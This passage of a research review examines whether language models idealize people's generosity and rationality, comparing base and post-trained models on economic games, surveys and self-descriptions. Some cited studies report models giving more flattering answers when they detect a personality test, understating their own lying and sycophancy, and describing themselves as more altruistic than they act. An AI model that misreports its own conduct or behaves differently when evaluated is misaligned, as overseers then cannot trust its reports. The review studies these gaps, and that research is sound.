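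Correlation would also barely fall under the kind of bias that the explanation predicts. If judges reward cooperation equally in every situation, with a reward/β of 1, the formula turns correct forecasts of 20, 40 and 60% into 40, 64 and 80%, which still have a correlation of 0.99 with the true rates.

A general leaning towards kindness therefore can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B's correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.03. The model's predictions of which offers people are more likely to accept must have changed. The reward could vary between situations, but then the explanation needs to specify how. The results from prompts with different characters are also evidence against a general leaning towards kindness. If post-trained models failed because they were too fair by default, telling them to maximize personal gain should have helped. But base models beat them by 100 to 6 with that instruction,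 and by 98 to 4 when the prompt described someone who values fairness.

Overconfidence might explain part of the fall. A post-trained model's word probabilities reflect its confidence in its answer, which can differ from its estimate of the share of people who would choose that answer. Suppose people accept some offers 60% of the time and others 90% of the time. A model that gives the more likely answer with near certainty predicts "accept" for all of them, so its forecasts no longer distinguish the two groups. If researchers asked the same model for a percentage, it might give 60 and 90. Shapira and colleagues read every forecast from the word probabilities, so their results may understate how well post-trained models can predict people.

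The study also leaves out the models that most people use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models, so all 120 pairs come from developers who publish both versions. The largest model has 72 billion parameters. Within this range, the base models' lead grew with size. In bargaining, for example, the typical gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

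### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Two studies of surveys and other single questions support the idea that post-training makes forecasts too one-sided. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on American opinion surveys. Its error measure reflects both how much of the forecast is misplaced and how far that part would have to move along the answer scale. The base model's error was 0.173 and the chat model's was 0.308. A forecast spread evenly over all the answers would have had an error of 0.178.

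The base model was hardly better than an even guess, and the chat model was much worse. Suh and colleagues found that the chat model put most of its probability on a single answer letter, such as "A". This is a problem with how the model answers multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that the model's predictions flatter Americans. The problem largely went away after the researchers trained both versions on results from other surveys, which left their errors almost equal, at 0.106 and 0.109.

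*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles (from choices13k). A score of 100 means that a model predicts the distribution of answers exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than assuming every answer is equally common. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that the effect of post-training depended on how much people agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two answers), and lowered the score where people were more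 divided.

The researchers estimate that post-training directly raises scores by about 6.5 points, probably because models follow the instructions better, and lowers them by about 1.7 points because the forecasts become too narrow. Large models gained overall, with Qwen2.5 72B rising from 13.3 to 27.6 after post-training. Some small models got worse.

This seems to conflict with the results from repeated games, where base models did better and their lead grew with size. One reason could be that SimBench has no histories to continue. Another is that Hu and colleagues read the base models' forecasts from word probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because the post-trained models did much better that way. This shows what each kind of model can do with a suitable method, but some of the post-trained models' advantage may come from the difference in method.

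A forecast that puts too much weight on a few answers can overstate people's selfishness as easily as their generosity. In SimBench, even the best models did very badly on questionnaires about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies, often worse than if they had treated every answer as equally likely. This is the benchmark's clearest hint that models idealize people. A model that predicts people will reject such statements would get this result, but the score doesn't measure the direction of the error.

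SimBench's results suggest that base models might forecast dictator games better than post-trained models. If we group Capraro and colleagues' results for 41 experiments into people who give nothing, half, everything or some other amount, the entropy is about 0.93, well into the range where post-training lowered SimBench scores. This is only a guess, because the entropy depends on how we group the answers.

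### Imitation before preference training

Most comparisons of base and post-trained models combine the effect of preference training with that of the earlier stage, in which models learn to imitate good answers. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages by testing the base model, the version after imitation and a later version trained on preferences or other rewards in seven series of open models. Shapira and colleagues count DeepSeekMath 7B Instruct as an aligned model, but *Coopshift* uses it as the imitation stage.

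Each version played with copies of itself for 200 rounds, so the experiment measures how models act, not what they predict about people. The table gives average cooperation in two of the seven games when players could see the previous 40 rounds.

| Game | Base model | After imitation | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with three players | 54% | 14% | 10% |

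Post-training made the models less cooperative, mostly during imitation training, before any preference training. Post-trained models also reacted more to a long history. Averaged over six games, showing players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after imitation training, and 11 points in the final versions. The seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, rewards the player who claims the smaller amount. Post-trained models made higher claims in it than base models did, which were further from the equilibrium.

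These results contradict the simple idea that preference training makes models kinder, but they don't show that base models are generous. In the prisoner's dilemma, base models cooperated 53 to 54% of the time, close to chance, however much cooperation benefited the others. The prompts also told players to aim for a high long-run payoff, which a model that has learned to follow instructions may pursue by defecting. Most of the small post-trained models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the effect of post-training probably also depends on the prompt.

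### The missing test for dictator and ultimatum games

The strongest evidence that models overestimate generosity comes from forecasts of dictator games. No published study appears to compare such forecasts before and after preference training, or to compare how the same model plays standard dictator or ultimatum games at each stage. Chan and colleagues came closest by testing GPT-3 on everyday stories about sharing, but they asked it what a character should do, not what people do.

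Shapira and colleagues' bargaining game resembles the responder's side of the ultimatum game, because a player who keeps refusing can end up with nothing. But a first-round refusal usually leads to a counteroffer, so it costs the player much less than a refusal in an ultimatum game. Post-trained models predicted first-round responses better than base models did.

Results from a post-trained model alone can't show whether preference training made it more generous. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46% in a dictator game, compared with 49% when told to be generous and 22% when told to be selfish. Zhang and colleagues could also make it give more or less by changing internal activity linked to the difference between generous and selfish choices. The model can therefore still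 act selfishly, but by default it behaves almost as if someone had asked it to be generous. The same could be true of the base model, whose predictions come from text that often praises generosity.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily, because Capraro and colleagues' dictator instructions are public and several developers publish their models at every stage of training. They could use the same method to have each version forecast the share of people who make each choice, then report whether the average is too high or too low. If the base model already forecast gifts of about 40%, the excess would probably come from the text it was trained on. If the excess appeared only after imitation or after preference training, that stage would be the more likely source.

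## Attempts to bring the predictions closer to real behaviour

Attempts to correct the error provide indirect evidence about its cause. If a new prompt makes a model's predictions accurate, the model already had the information about how people behave but wasn't using it. If only training on human choices helps, the model may have lacked that information. The second inference is weaker because such training can also teach a model to use what it already knows.

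### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered 4 when asked to roll a die. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, got nearly even results by asking for several rolls at once, each with its probability. The model had evidently learned how dice behave, but its answers to requests for a single roll didn't reflect this.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame this repetition partly on judges who prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and found that people tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. Suppose the reward in preference training includes α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability *p*(*x*), and *r*(*x*) is the rest of the reward. The new probability is then proportional to

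*p*(*x*)^γ × exp(*r*(*x*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any γ above 1 makes common answers more common. This preference for typical text idealizes people only where the most common answer is already close to the ideal. In the previous section's invented example, the base model gave nothing, a fifth, half or everything with probabilities of 40, 25, 30 and 5%. If γ is 2 and the other rewards are equal, these become 51, 20, 29 and 1%. Average giving falls from 25 to 19%, so the model's answers become more selfish.

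Preference training also causes only part of the repetition. In a poem-writing test with versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, the variety score fell from 45% for the base model to 21% after imitation training, and then to 11% after preference training. With the new prompt, the score stayed at about 30% through the later stages.

The researchers compared the method with human behaviour using conversations from *Persuasion for Good* (2019), in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. According to *Refine and Imitate* (2020), 54% donated and the average gift was 35 cents. Nine models simulated the person being persuaded in 200 of these conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the persuader. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies with a probability for each, and a program picked one.

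The table shows averages over the nine models, with a small model trained on the human conversations for comparison. The first measure is the largest gap, at any amount, between the shares of real and simulated people who gave that amount or less. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Method | Gap from human distribution | Average error per conversation |
|---|---|---|
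| One reply at a time | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| Several replies, no probabilities | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Several replies with probabilities, random pick | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Five replies with probabilities, pick weighted by probability | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on human conversations | 0.119 | 0.608 |

Both versions of the method brought the donations closer to the human distribution for all nine models. But asking for several replies without probabilities achieved more than half of the best average improvement, and the most successful version didn't use the stated probabilities to pick a reply. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possibilities when simply asked for all of them and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

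The method hardly improved predictions of individual donations. If the errors are in dollars and the test conversations were typical, always predicting a donation of zero would have missed by only about 35 cents. Even the model trained on human conversations did worse than this. These measures also don't show whether the simulated donations were too generous.

The results suggest that post-trained models have learned more about the variety of human behaviour than their single answers show. But according to the researchers' theory, the prompt recovers what the base model learned from text. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each name appears in a large collection of training text. If that text overstates people's generosity, the recovered distribution will too. GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game also described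 a whole distribution, and they were still too high.

### Training on millions of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, made by training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to predict choices in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, mostly about learning and decision-making. Each transcript includes the instructions and everything one participant saw and chose.

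The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice, so lower is better. Llama scored 0.58 and Centaur 0.44, so the typical probability of the actual choice rose from about 56% to 64%. Psychological models designed for particular tasks scored 0.56.

Since Llama was a base model here, preference training can't have caused the errors that Centaur corrected. Either Llama had not learned enough about these choices from ordinary text, or it needed training on this kind of transcript.

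Centaur also improved on its base model in experiments outside its training data:

| New experiment | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Choice between three uncertain options instead of two | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.92 | 1.65 |

Centaur also reproduced some of the variety among people. When it played a two-stage learning task without being given human choices, its simulated players included the different kinds of learners found among real participants. Binz and colleagues report good predictions in economic games too, but their measure doesn't show whether the remaining errors overestimate people's rationality or generosity.

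Critics question whether Centaur responds to the experiments at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialized psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and on two when only the sequence of choices remained. It also beat them on all four with instructions to always answer "J", which Liu and Ding take as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions.

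The "J" test is less convincing than the others. The transcript showed a person who did not always choose J, so a good forecaster should have ignored the instruction to choose J. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text on every task, so it uses some of the information in it.

Centaur's results without instructions are a more serious problem. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices. When they removed those choices, Centaur did worse than specialized models on some tasks. A one-shot dictator game has no earlier choices to learn from, so Centaur's average results may be weak evidence of how well it would predict one.

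Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Bowers and colleagues report in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. A model doesn't have to work like a human mind to predict behaviour, but if it behaves implausibly when experiments are changed, its predictions for new experiments would be unreliable.

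Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when its article was published. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later partly addressed the doubts about new tasks, using Psych-201, a larger dataset with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur's predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations on average, whereas ordinary training to follow instructions made models' predictions 0.11 standard deviations worse than those of their base models. But the Psych-201 transcripts also contain people's earlier choices, so the result doesn't show how much Centaur depends on those choices.

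The 2026 study also suggests that restoring the spread of answers isn't enough. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models identify the most common choice less often than base models do, which wouldn't happen if they were merely too confident in that choice.

### Profiles from earlier games

Describing the participant in the prompt takes fewer resources than further training, but how well it works depends on the description. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, education and questionnaire results, which hardly changed the predictions of individuals. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, from November 2026, instead uses records of how people played earlier games.

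Na, Zhu and colleagues had one language model read a participant's record and rate traits from 0 to 10, with evidence for each. For example, someone who contributes 20, 20 and 18 points to a public good, then only 4 after two others give nothing, might get 8 for withdrawing when others behave badly. A second model received the profile and played the game. The researchers selected the traits that worked best in some versions of a game, then tested them against new participants playing under different rules.

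They used public goods games, the 11–20 game and a bargaining game in which three players trade chips without knowing what the chips are worth to the others. In the table, 0 is the score of a simple baseline such as random choice, and 100 means the simulated results are about as close to the human ones as a second human sample would be.

| Description in the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | 11–20 game |
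|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Best single trait | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All traits | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

A single trait did at least as well as the full profile. In public goods games, the best trait was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others behave badly. Most of the small models in Bin Tareaf's experiments failed to reduce their contributions over time, so this trait may add a reaction that models often lack. Other plausible traits, such as a tendency to make promises, made the simulation worse.

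In the 11–20 game, the profiles restored the overall spread of requests but did not improve predictions of how people respond to a particular set of payoffs. The improved score compares all requests made under the same type of bonus rule together, so a model can do well by producing the right mix of requests even if it assigns them to the wrong versions of the game. When Na and colleagues scored each version separately, the simulation without a profile did better.

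Profiles also transferred poorly between some games. The best trait from the 11–20 game lowered the public goods score from −1 to −68, although traits from the other two games improved the 11–20 simulation. The best traits differed between language models, so how well a trait works depends partly on how the model responds to it.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the activity that makes the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B more or less generous. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often correspond to recognizable ideas.

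The researchers compared prompts that differed only in whether they called the player "generous" or "selfish". They kept 2,048 features (about 0.02% of the total) that differed consistently across nine versions of this comparison. To interpret these features, they looked at which words each one made more likely. Among the features about strategy, about two thirds promoted words related to self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal", and a third promoted words related to fairness, such as "split" and "equal".

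They also sorted the features by the tasks that activated them. One group of 328 was more active in multi-step reasoning, and another of 327 in quicker judgments, such as whether a sentence is positive. To test whether the features affect giving, they kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the "selfish" one. Changing the reasoning group lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the quick-judgment group and 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features.

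For a neutral prompt, the researchers combined the differences in both groups into one direction, **f**, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal activity **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α**f**.

Here α sets the strength of the change. Positive values moved gifts towards an equal split and negative values towards zero. The same direction also worked in other games. In the trust game, where an investor sends money to another player who can return some of it, the model invested 16% by default, 43% with α at 1 and 3% with α at −1. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the intervention did not just raise or lower every number.

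These experiments show that particular features influence the model's generosity, but not whether those features came from the original text or later training. It is also unknown whether the same change would correct the model's forecasts of people.

### Average, spread and new situations

Adjusting internal activity is the only one of these four remedies that clearly controls the average choice. A researcher could choose α so that the model gives 28% in the dictator game, but would need human data to know the target. The same setting would reduce investment in the trust game, even if the model had not been investing too much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test whether any setting reproduces the human spread of choices.

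Verbalized Sampling and behavioural profiles bring the spread of predicted behaviour closer to the spread among people, and Centaur reproduces the human spread in at least some learning tasks. The published results for these methods mostly measure overall fit or distance, so they don't show that any of the three removes excess generosity or rationality from the average prediction.

Centaur has the broadest evidence that it works in new experiments, although it may rely heavily on people's earlier choices. Profiles work under new rules for the same kind of game but can make predictions worse in a different kind. Verbalized Sampling needs no human data and makes responses more varied in many tasks, but only the donation test compared them with human choices.

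The success of prompting suggests that part of the error comes from how post-trained models turn what they learned in training into a single answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because human data also improved a base model's predictions.

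## What models say about their own generosity and rationality

Developers and users ask models about themselves, for example whether they would lie under pressure or put others' interests first. The answers may contain the same kind of error as models' predictions about people. GPT-4 forecast that people would give away 42% in dictator games, but they gave 31%. If a model describes people as more admirable than they usually are, and describes itself by the same process, it should also describe itself as more generous than it is.

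The assumption that the process is the same is doubtful. A model learns about people mainly from human writing, but developers also train it to have a particular character. That training could change how the model describes itself, how it acts, or both.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Under the shared-ideal explanation, the same habit of idealizing affects a model's descriptions of people and of itself, so the models that describe people too favourably by the widest margin should also do so for themselves. Under the trained-character explanation, post-training teaches a model to describe itself as generous, whatever it has learned about people. Its self-description should be too favourable, but its forecasts of people could be accurate. Under the sincere-conduct explanation, the model's conduct matches its self-description.

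The table gives invented results for a dictator game in which people give 28%.

| Explanation | Forecast for people | Model says it gives | Model gives | Error about people | Error about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ideal | 42% | 50% | 36% | +14 | +14 |
| Trained character | 28% | 50% | 36% | 0 | +14 |
| Sincere conduct | 42% | 50% | 50% | +14 | 0 |

In their self-descriptions, all three models give half. The sincere model does give half, so its self-description is correct even though its forecast for people is 14 points too high. Researchers therefore need to compare a favourable self-description with the model's behaviour before treating it as evidence of error.

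A model could make both errors for two separate reasons, so testing the shared-ideal explanation requires comparing many models. The explanations can also overlap. If the shared ideal shapes a model's behavior as well as its descriptions, the model may behave as the ideal describes and so make no error about itself.

### Answers to personality tests

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. People generally consider it better to score high on four of these traits and low on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The researchers varied how many questions a model saw in one conversation. The table shows GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 5 and how much they changed, measured in standard deviations of human scores.

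| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that models give more desirable answers when they detect that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified such a test from five random questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test also made its answers more desirable, even with only one question. Part of the effect may be a tendency to agree with statements, because the shift toward desirable answers fell by about half when the researchers reworded every item so that agreement meant a low score on the trait.

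GPT-4 therefore gave two quite different descriptions of itself, depending on how the researchers presented the questions. The study can't show which was more accurate, because it didn't measure behaviour. The researchers also didn't ask the models to fill in the questionnaire for an average person, which would have shown whether they idealize others in the same way.

Newer models still describe themselves favourably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. The human figures are also self-reports, so GPT-5 described itself as more agreeable than people describe themselves. But it scored 3.10 for extraversion, slightly below the human average of 3.18. These scores look more like the character of a calm, diligent assistant than a general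 habit of choosing the desirable answer.

Comparisons with base models also suggest that post-training shapes how models describe themselves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less across attempts. But a base model has no settled character to report, so post-training may have created the self-description rather than made an existing one more flattering.

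### Stated and measured altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared what 24 models said about their altruism with what they chose. Each model rated 15 statements about itself from 1 to 7, such as one about giving moral weight to people who are not in the conversation. Each also chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations, such as whether to keep $10 or split it equally.

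The models rated their own altruism 5.65 on average, which Andric converts to 77.5% of the way from 1 to 7. They chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points, and that 18 of the 24 overestimate it by more than 5 points.

But these percentages measure different things. A rating of 5.65 means the model agrees fairly strongly with statements about altruism, not that it predicts it will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. The behavioural score depends on which situations the researcher includes. In one, the model must choose whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. Replacing it with an easier request would probably raise the score without making any model more altruistic. In a pilot test that offered a balanced third option, every model chose it every time.

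The models also made their choices as advisers to a friend, while the ratings were about themselves. This could matter a great deal, because a model that protects a friend's money may still be generous with its own, as the larger Llama was in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games.

Differences between models are more informative than the average gap, because every model faced the same questions. The table shows four of them.

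| Model | Self-description | Altruistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet described itself as very altruistic and, consistent with that, made the most altruistic choices of all 24 models. Grok 4 Fast described itself even more favourably but chose the altruistic option only slightly more than half the time. Across all the models, the correlation between self-description and choices was 0.36, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.66. A model's self-description may therefore help predict its choices, but 24 models are too few to tell how much.

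### When words change and choices do not

Han and colleagues also tested whether self-described traits predict behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The tasks measured risk-taking, social stereotyping, two aspects of honesty, and how often a model gave in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in studies of people, which is about what chance would produce. For Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links went in the human direction.

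Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often they gave in to the user. None of the tasks measured generosity, though. Models that fail to follow human patterns also aren't necessarily flattering themselves, since a model can be agreeable and still hold to its opinion.

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 open models personalities ranging from fair to ruthless and had them play an ultimatum game with €40. Proposers could offer €20 or €8, and responders had to accept or refuse an offer of €8. Proposers offered the equal split 91% of the time with the fairest personality and 17% of the time with the most ruthless.

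The models also explained their choices, and the share of explanations containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% with the fairest personality to 9% with the most ruthless. This happened in both roles. Yet the responders' acceptance rate rose from 69% to 92% at the middle level and then fell to 75%. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personality changed what responders wrote without a corresponding change in what they did.

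The conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because a selfish responder accepts €8 as better than nothing, while a kind one may accept it so that the proposer doesn't lose €32. Both explanations could be accurate. Five of the models accepted every offer whatever their personality, which suggests a fixed response but doesn't show that the reasons they gave were flattering.

People's stated values don't predict their choices very well either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models and 47 Americans completed a questionnaire about their values and then chose what to do in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These correlations cover only ten values, so the difference means little. A weak match between a model's stated values and its choices therefore doesn't by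 itself suggest that the model describes itself too favorably.

### Predicting oneself and predicting AI in general

A cleaner approach is to have a model predict its own behaviour and then measure that behaviour on the same scale. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* for nine tests of behaviour, most of them about misconduct such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine models from six companies, running three of them both with and without reasoning.

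When the models had only a description of the situations, they understated their harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour, so they barely indicated in which situations the models would behave worse. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave a higher correlation of 0.28, and averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

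These self-descriptions seem to draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave, adjusted in the model's favour. Predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general. An idealization that applied equally to every subject should not produce this difference, so the result favours the trained-character explanation. However, Blandfort and Pawar compared the model with other AI systems, not with people.

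Models can learn to predict themselves to some extent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained to do the same. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training improved a model's predictions of the behaviour it covered. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

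### What models expect of other players

If a model based its predictions about everyone, including itself, on one ideal, it should predict that others will act much as it does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested GPT-4o in three games and asked it what it would do and what the other participant would do. They took the instructions from an experiment in which 112 people had answered the same questions.

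The games were a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, and an ultimatum game that allowed only an equal or an unequal offer.

| Choice | People did | People expected | GPT-4o did | GPT-4o expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 11% | 2% | 33% |
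| Invest | 44% | 42% | 97% | 59% |
| Return money | 33% | 28% | 95% | 64% |
| Offer an equal split | 51% | 50% | 96% | 61% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 83% | 92% | 63% |

People's expectations were close to what people did. GPT-4o's predictions were 10 to 36 points too high for cooperation, trust and fairness, but still far below the levels in its own behavior. Its prediction of how many people would accept an unequal split was too low. The prompt didn't specify whether the other participant was human, so treating these answers as forecasts of people is an assumption.

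Some of GPT-4o's errors look like vagueness, since its predictions for the two most extreme human rates, 6% and 91%, were too close to 50%. But vagueness can't explain why it predicted that 67% of players would return cooperation when only 31% did, because that prediction is on the other side of 50%, closer to the ideal.

Except after a defection, GPT-4o cooperated 29 to 44 percentage points more often than it expected others to, which is evidence against the idea that it applies a single ideal equally to everyone. It seems to place people somewhere between their real behaviour and its own. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o may always make the choice it considers most likely. Its choices mostly fit this pattern, since it nearly always cooperated where it expected a majority to do so, and almost never did after a defection, where it expected only a third to cooperate. Its predictions and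 its own choices could then come from the same estimate of how people behave, and differ because the model has to turn a percentage into a single choice.

Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated and expected little cooperation from others, which also suggests that conduct and expectations are related. Of these three OpenAI models, the one that acted most generously also expected the most generosity, but three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

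Models distinguish themselves from people more sharply on rationality. In the number-guessing game, 21 of the models that Kim tested guessed much lower against other AI models than against humans. When Kim told them that their opponents were AI models "like you", the average guess fell further for 20 of the 21, by about 1.7 points overall. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves more rational than other AI models, and other AI models more rational than humans.

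The large difference between humans and AI models is hard to explain if the models apply one ideal of rationality to everyone. The further drop is weaker evidence of self-regard, because "like you" may only signal to the model that its opponents are advanced.

We can also check whether the models overrate their own kind. If all the opponents are copies of the model, the winning number is about two thirds of the model's own average guess. GPT-5 averaged 0.01, so guessing 0 was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6, so it should have guessed about 4 and, if anything, slightly underestimated how rational its copies were. In this game, the models' high estimates of their own rationality match how they play, as we would expect if their conduct were sincere, although many may just remember that the textbook answer is 0.

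With gambles, GPT-4o's forecasts of what people would choose followed expected value about as closely as its own choices did. This fits well with the model applying the same ideal of rationality to both. It may distinguish people from itself only when the task prompts it to, as a question about human opponents does.

### Changing a model's picture of people

The studies above observe models as they are, while *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) changed a model's beliefs about people and measured what else changed. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads. One version of the documents claimed that people mostly use chatbots to help others, and another claimed that people mostly use them to deceive and exploit others. The tasks and settings were the same across versions.

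The model trained on exploitative users became more distrustful and scored highest on a questionnaire about manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits. In a simulated fishery where five players could each safely take 10 tons in the first month, it took 23 on average, and the fishery collapsed. The fishery also collapsed when the researchers used new documents that contained as little as possible about how AI assistants behave, so the model wasn't merely copying accounts of bad AI.

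This is the best evidence for a link between a model's picture of people and its picture of itself. If text that makes people look worse also makes a model describe itself as worse, text that flatters people could make it describe itself as better. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on helpful users, but they didn't compare its beliefs with how real people behave, so the experiment doesn't measure idealization.

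The models' expectations also didn't always explain their behavior. In Kumar and colleagues' trust game, the models could send up to $10, and the other player received three times that amount. After seeing ten generous exchanges by a chatbot user, the version trained on helpful users and the version trained on exploitative users both expected about $15 back if they sent everything, but the first sent $8.60 and the second sent $3.70. When the researchers repeated the training with another model, OLMo 3.1, the distrustful version expected slightly more money back from a stranger than the trusting version did, but sent less.

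### A test of all four quantities

Choosing between the three explanations requires comparing a model's predictions of people's behaviour with what people did, and its predictions of its own behaviour with what it did. No published study appears to measure all four in the same models on the same task. Lu and colleagues come closest, but they didn't ask GPT-4o to predict its own choices separately from making them. Andric used different scales for models' self-descriptions and their behaviour, and didn't ask the models about people.

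Capraro and colleagues' public dictator game instructions would be a good starting point because they come with human results. In separate conversations, each model would predict how 1,000 people would divide the money, predict how it would divide the money itself if given the instructions 1,000 times, and then play 1,000 times. The model's play can't replace the human results, since Bin Tareaf found no model whose giving in the dictator game matched people's.

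Researchers would then calculate two signed errors for each model. The error about people is the model's forecast for people minus what people gave, and the error about itself is its prediction for itself minus what it gave. A strong positive correlation between the two errors across models would support a shared ideal. If the models' errors about themselves were large but unrelated to their errors about people, that would support a separately trained character. Errors about themselves close to zero would support sincere conduct.

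A correlation could also arise because some models give high numbers to any question. To check for this, researchers could ask half the questions about the share that the dictator keeps. On those questions, a model that tends to give high numbers would describe both itself and people as more selfish, while a model that idealizes would still describe both as generous.

The test would need about 30 models to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. It would need more if many of the models came from the same developer and shared their training. Including base models and each later stage of training would show whether the two errors appear at the same time. Base models would need a different question about themselves because they have no trained character that "you" would clearly refer to.
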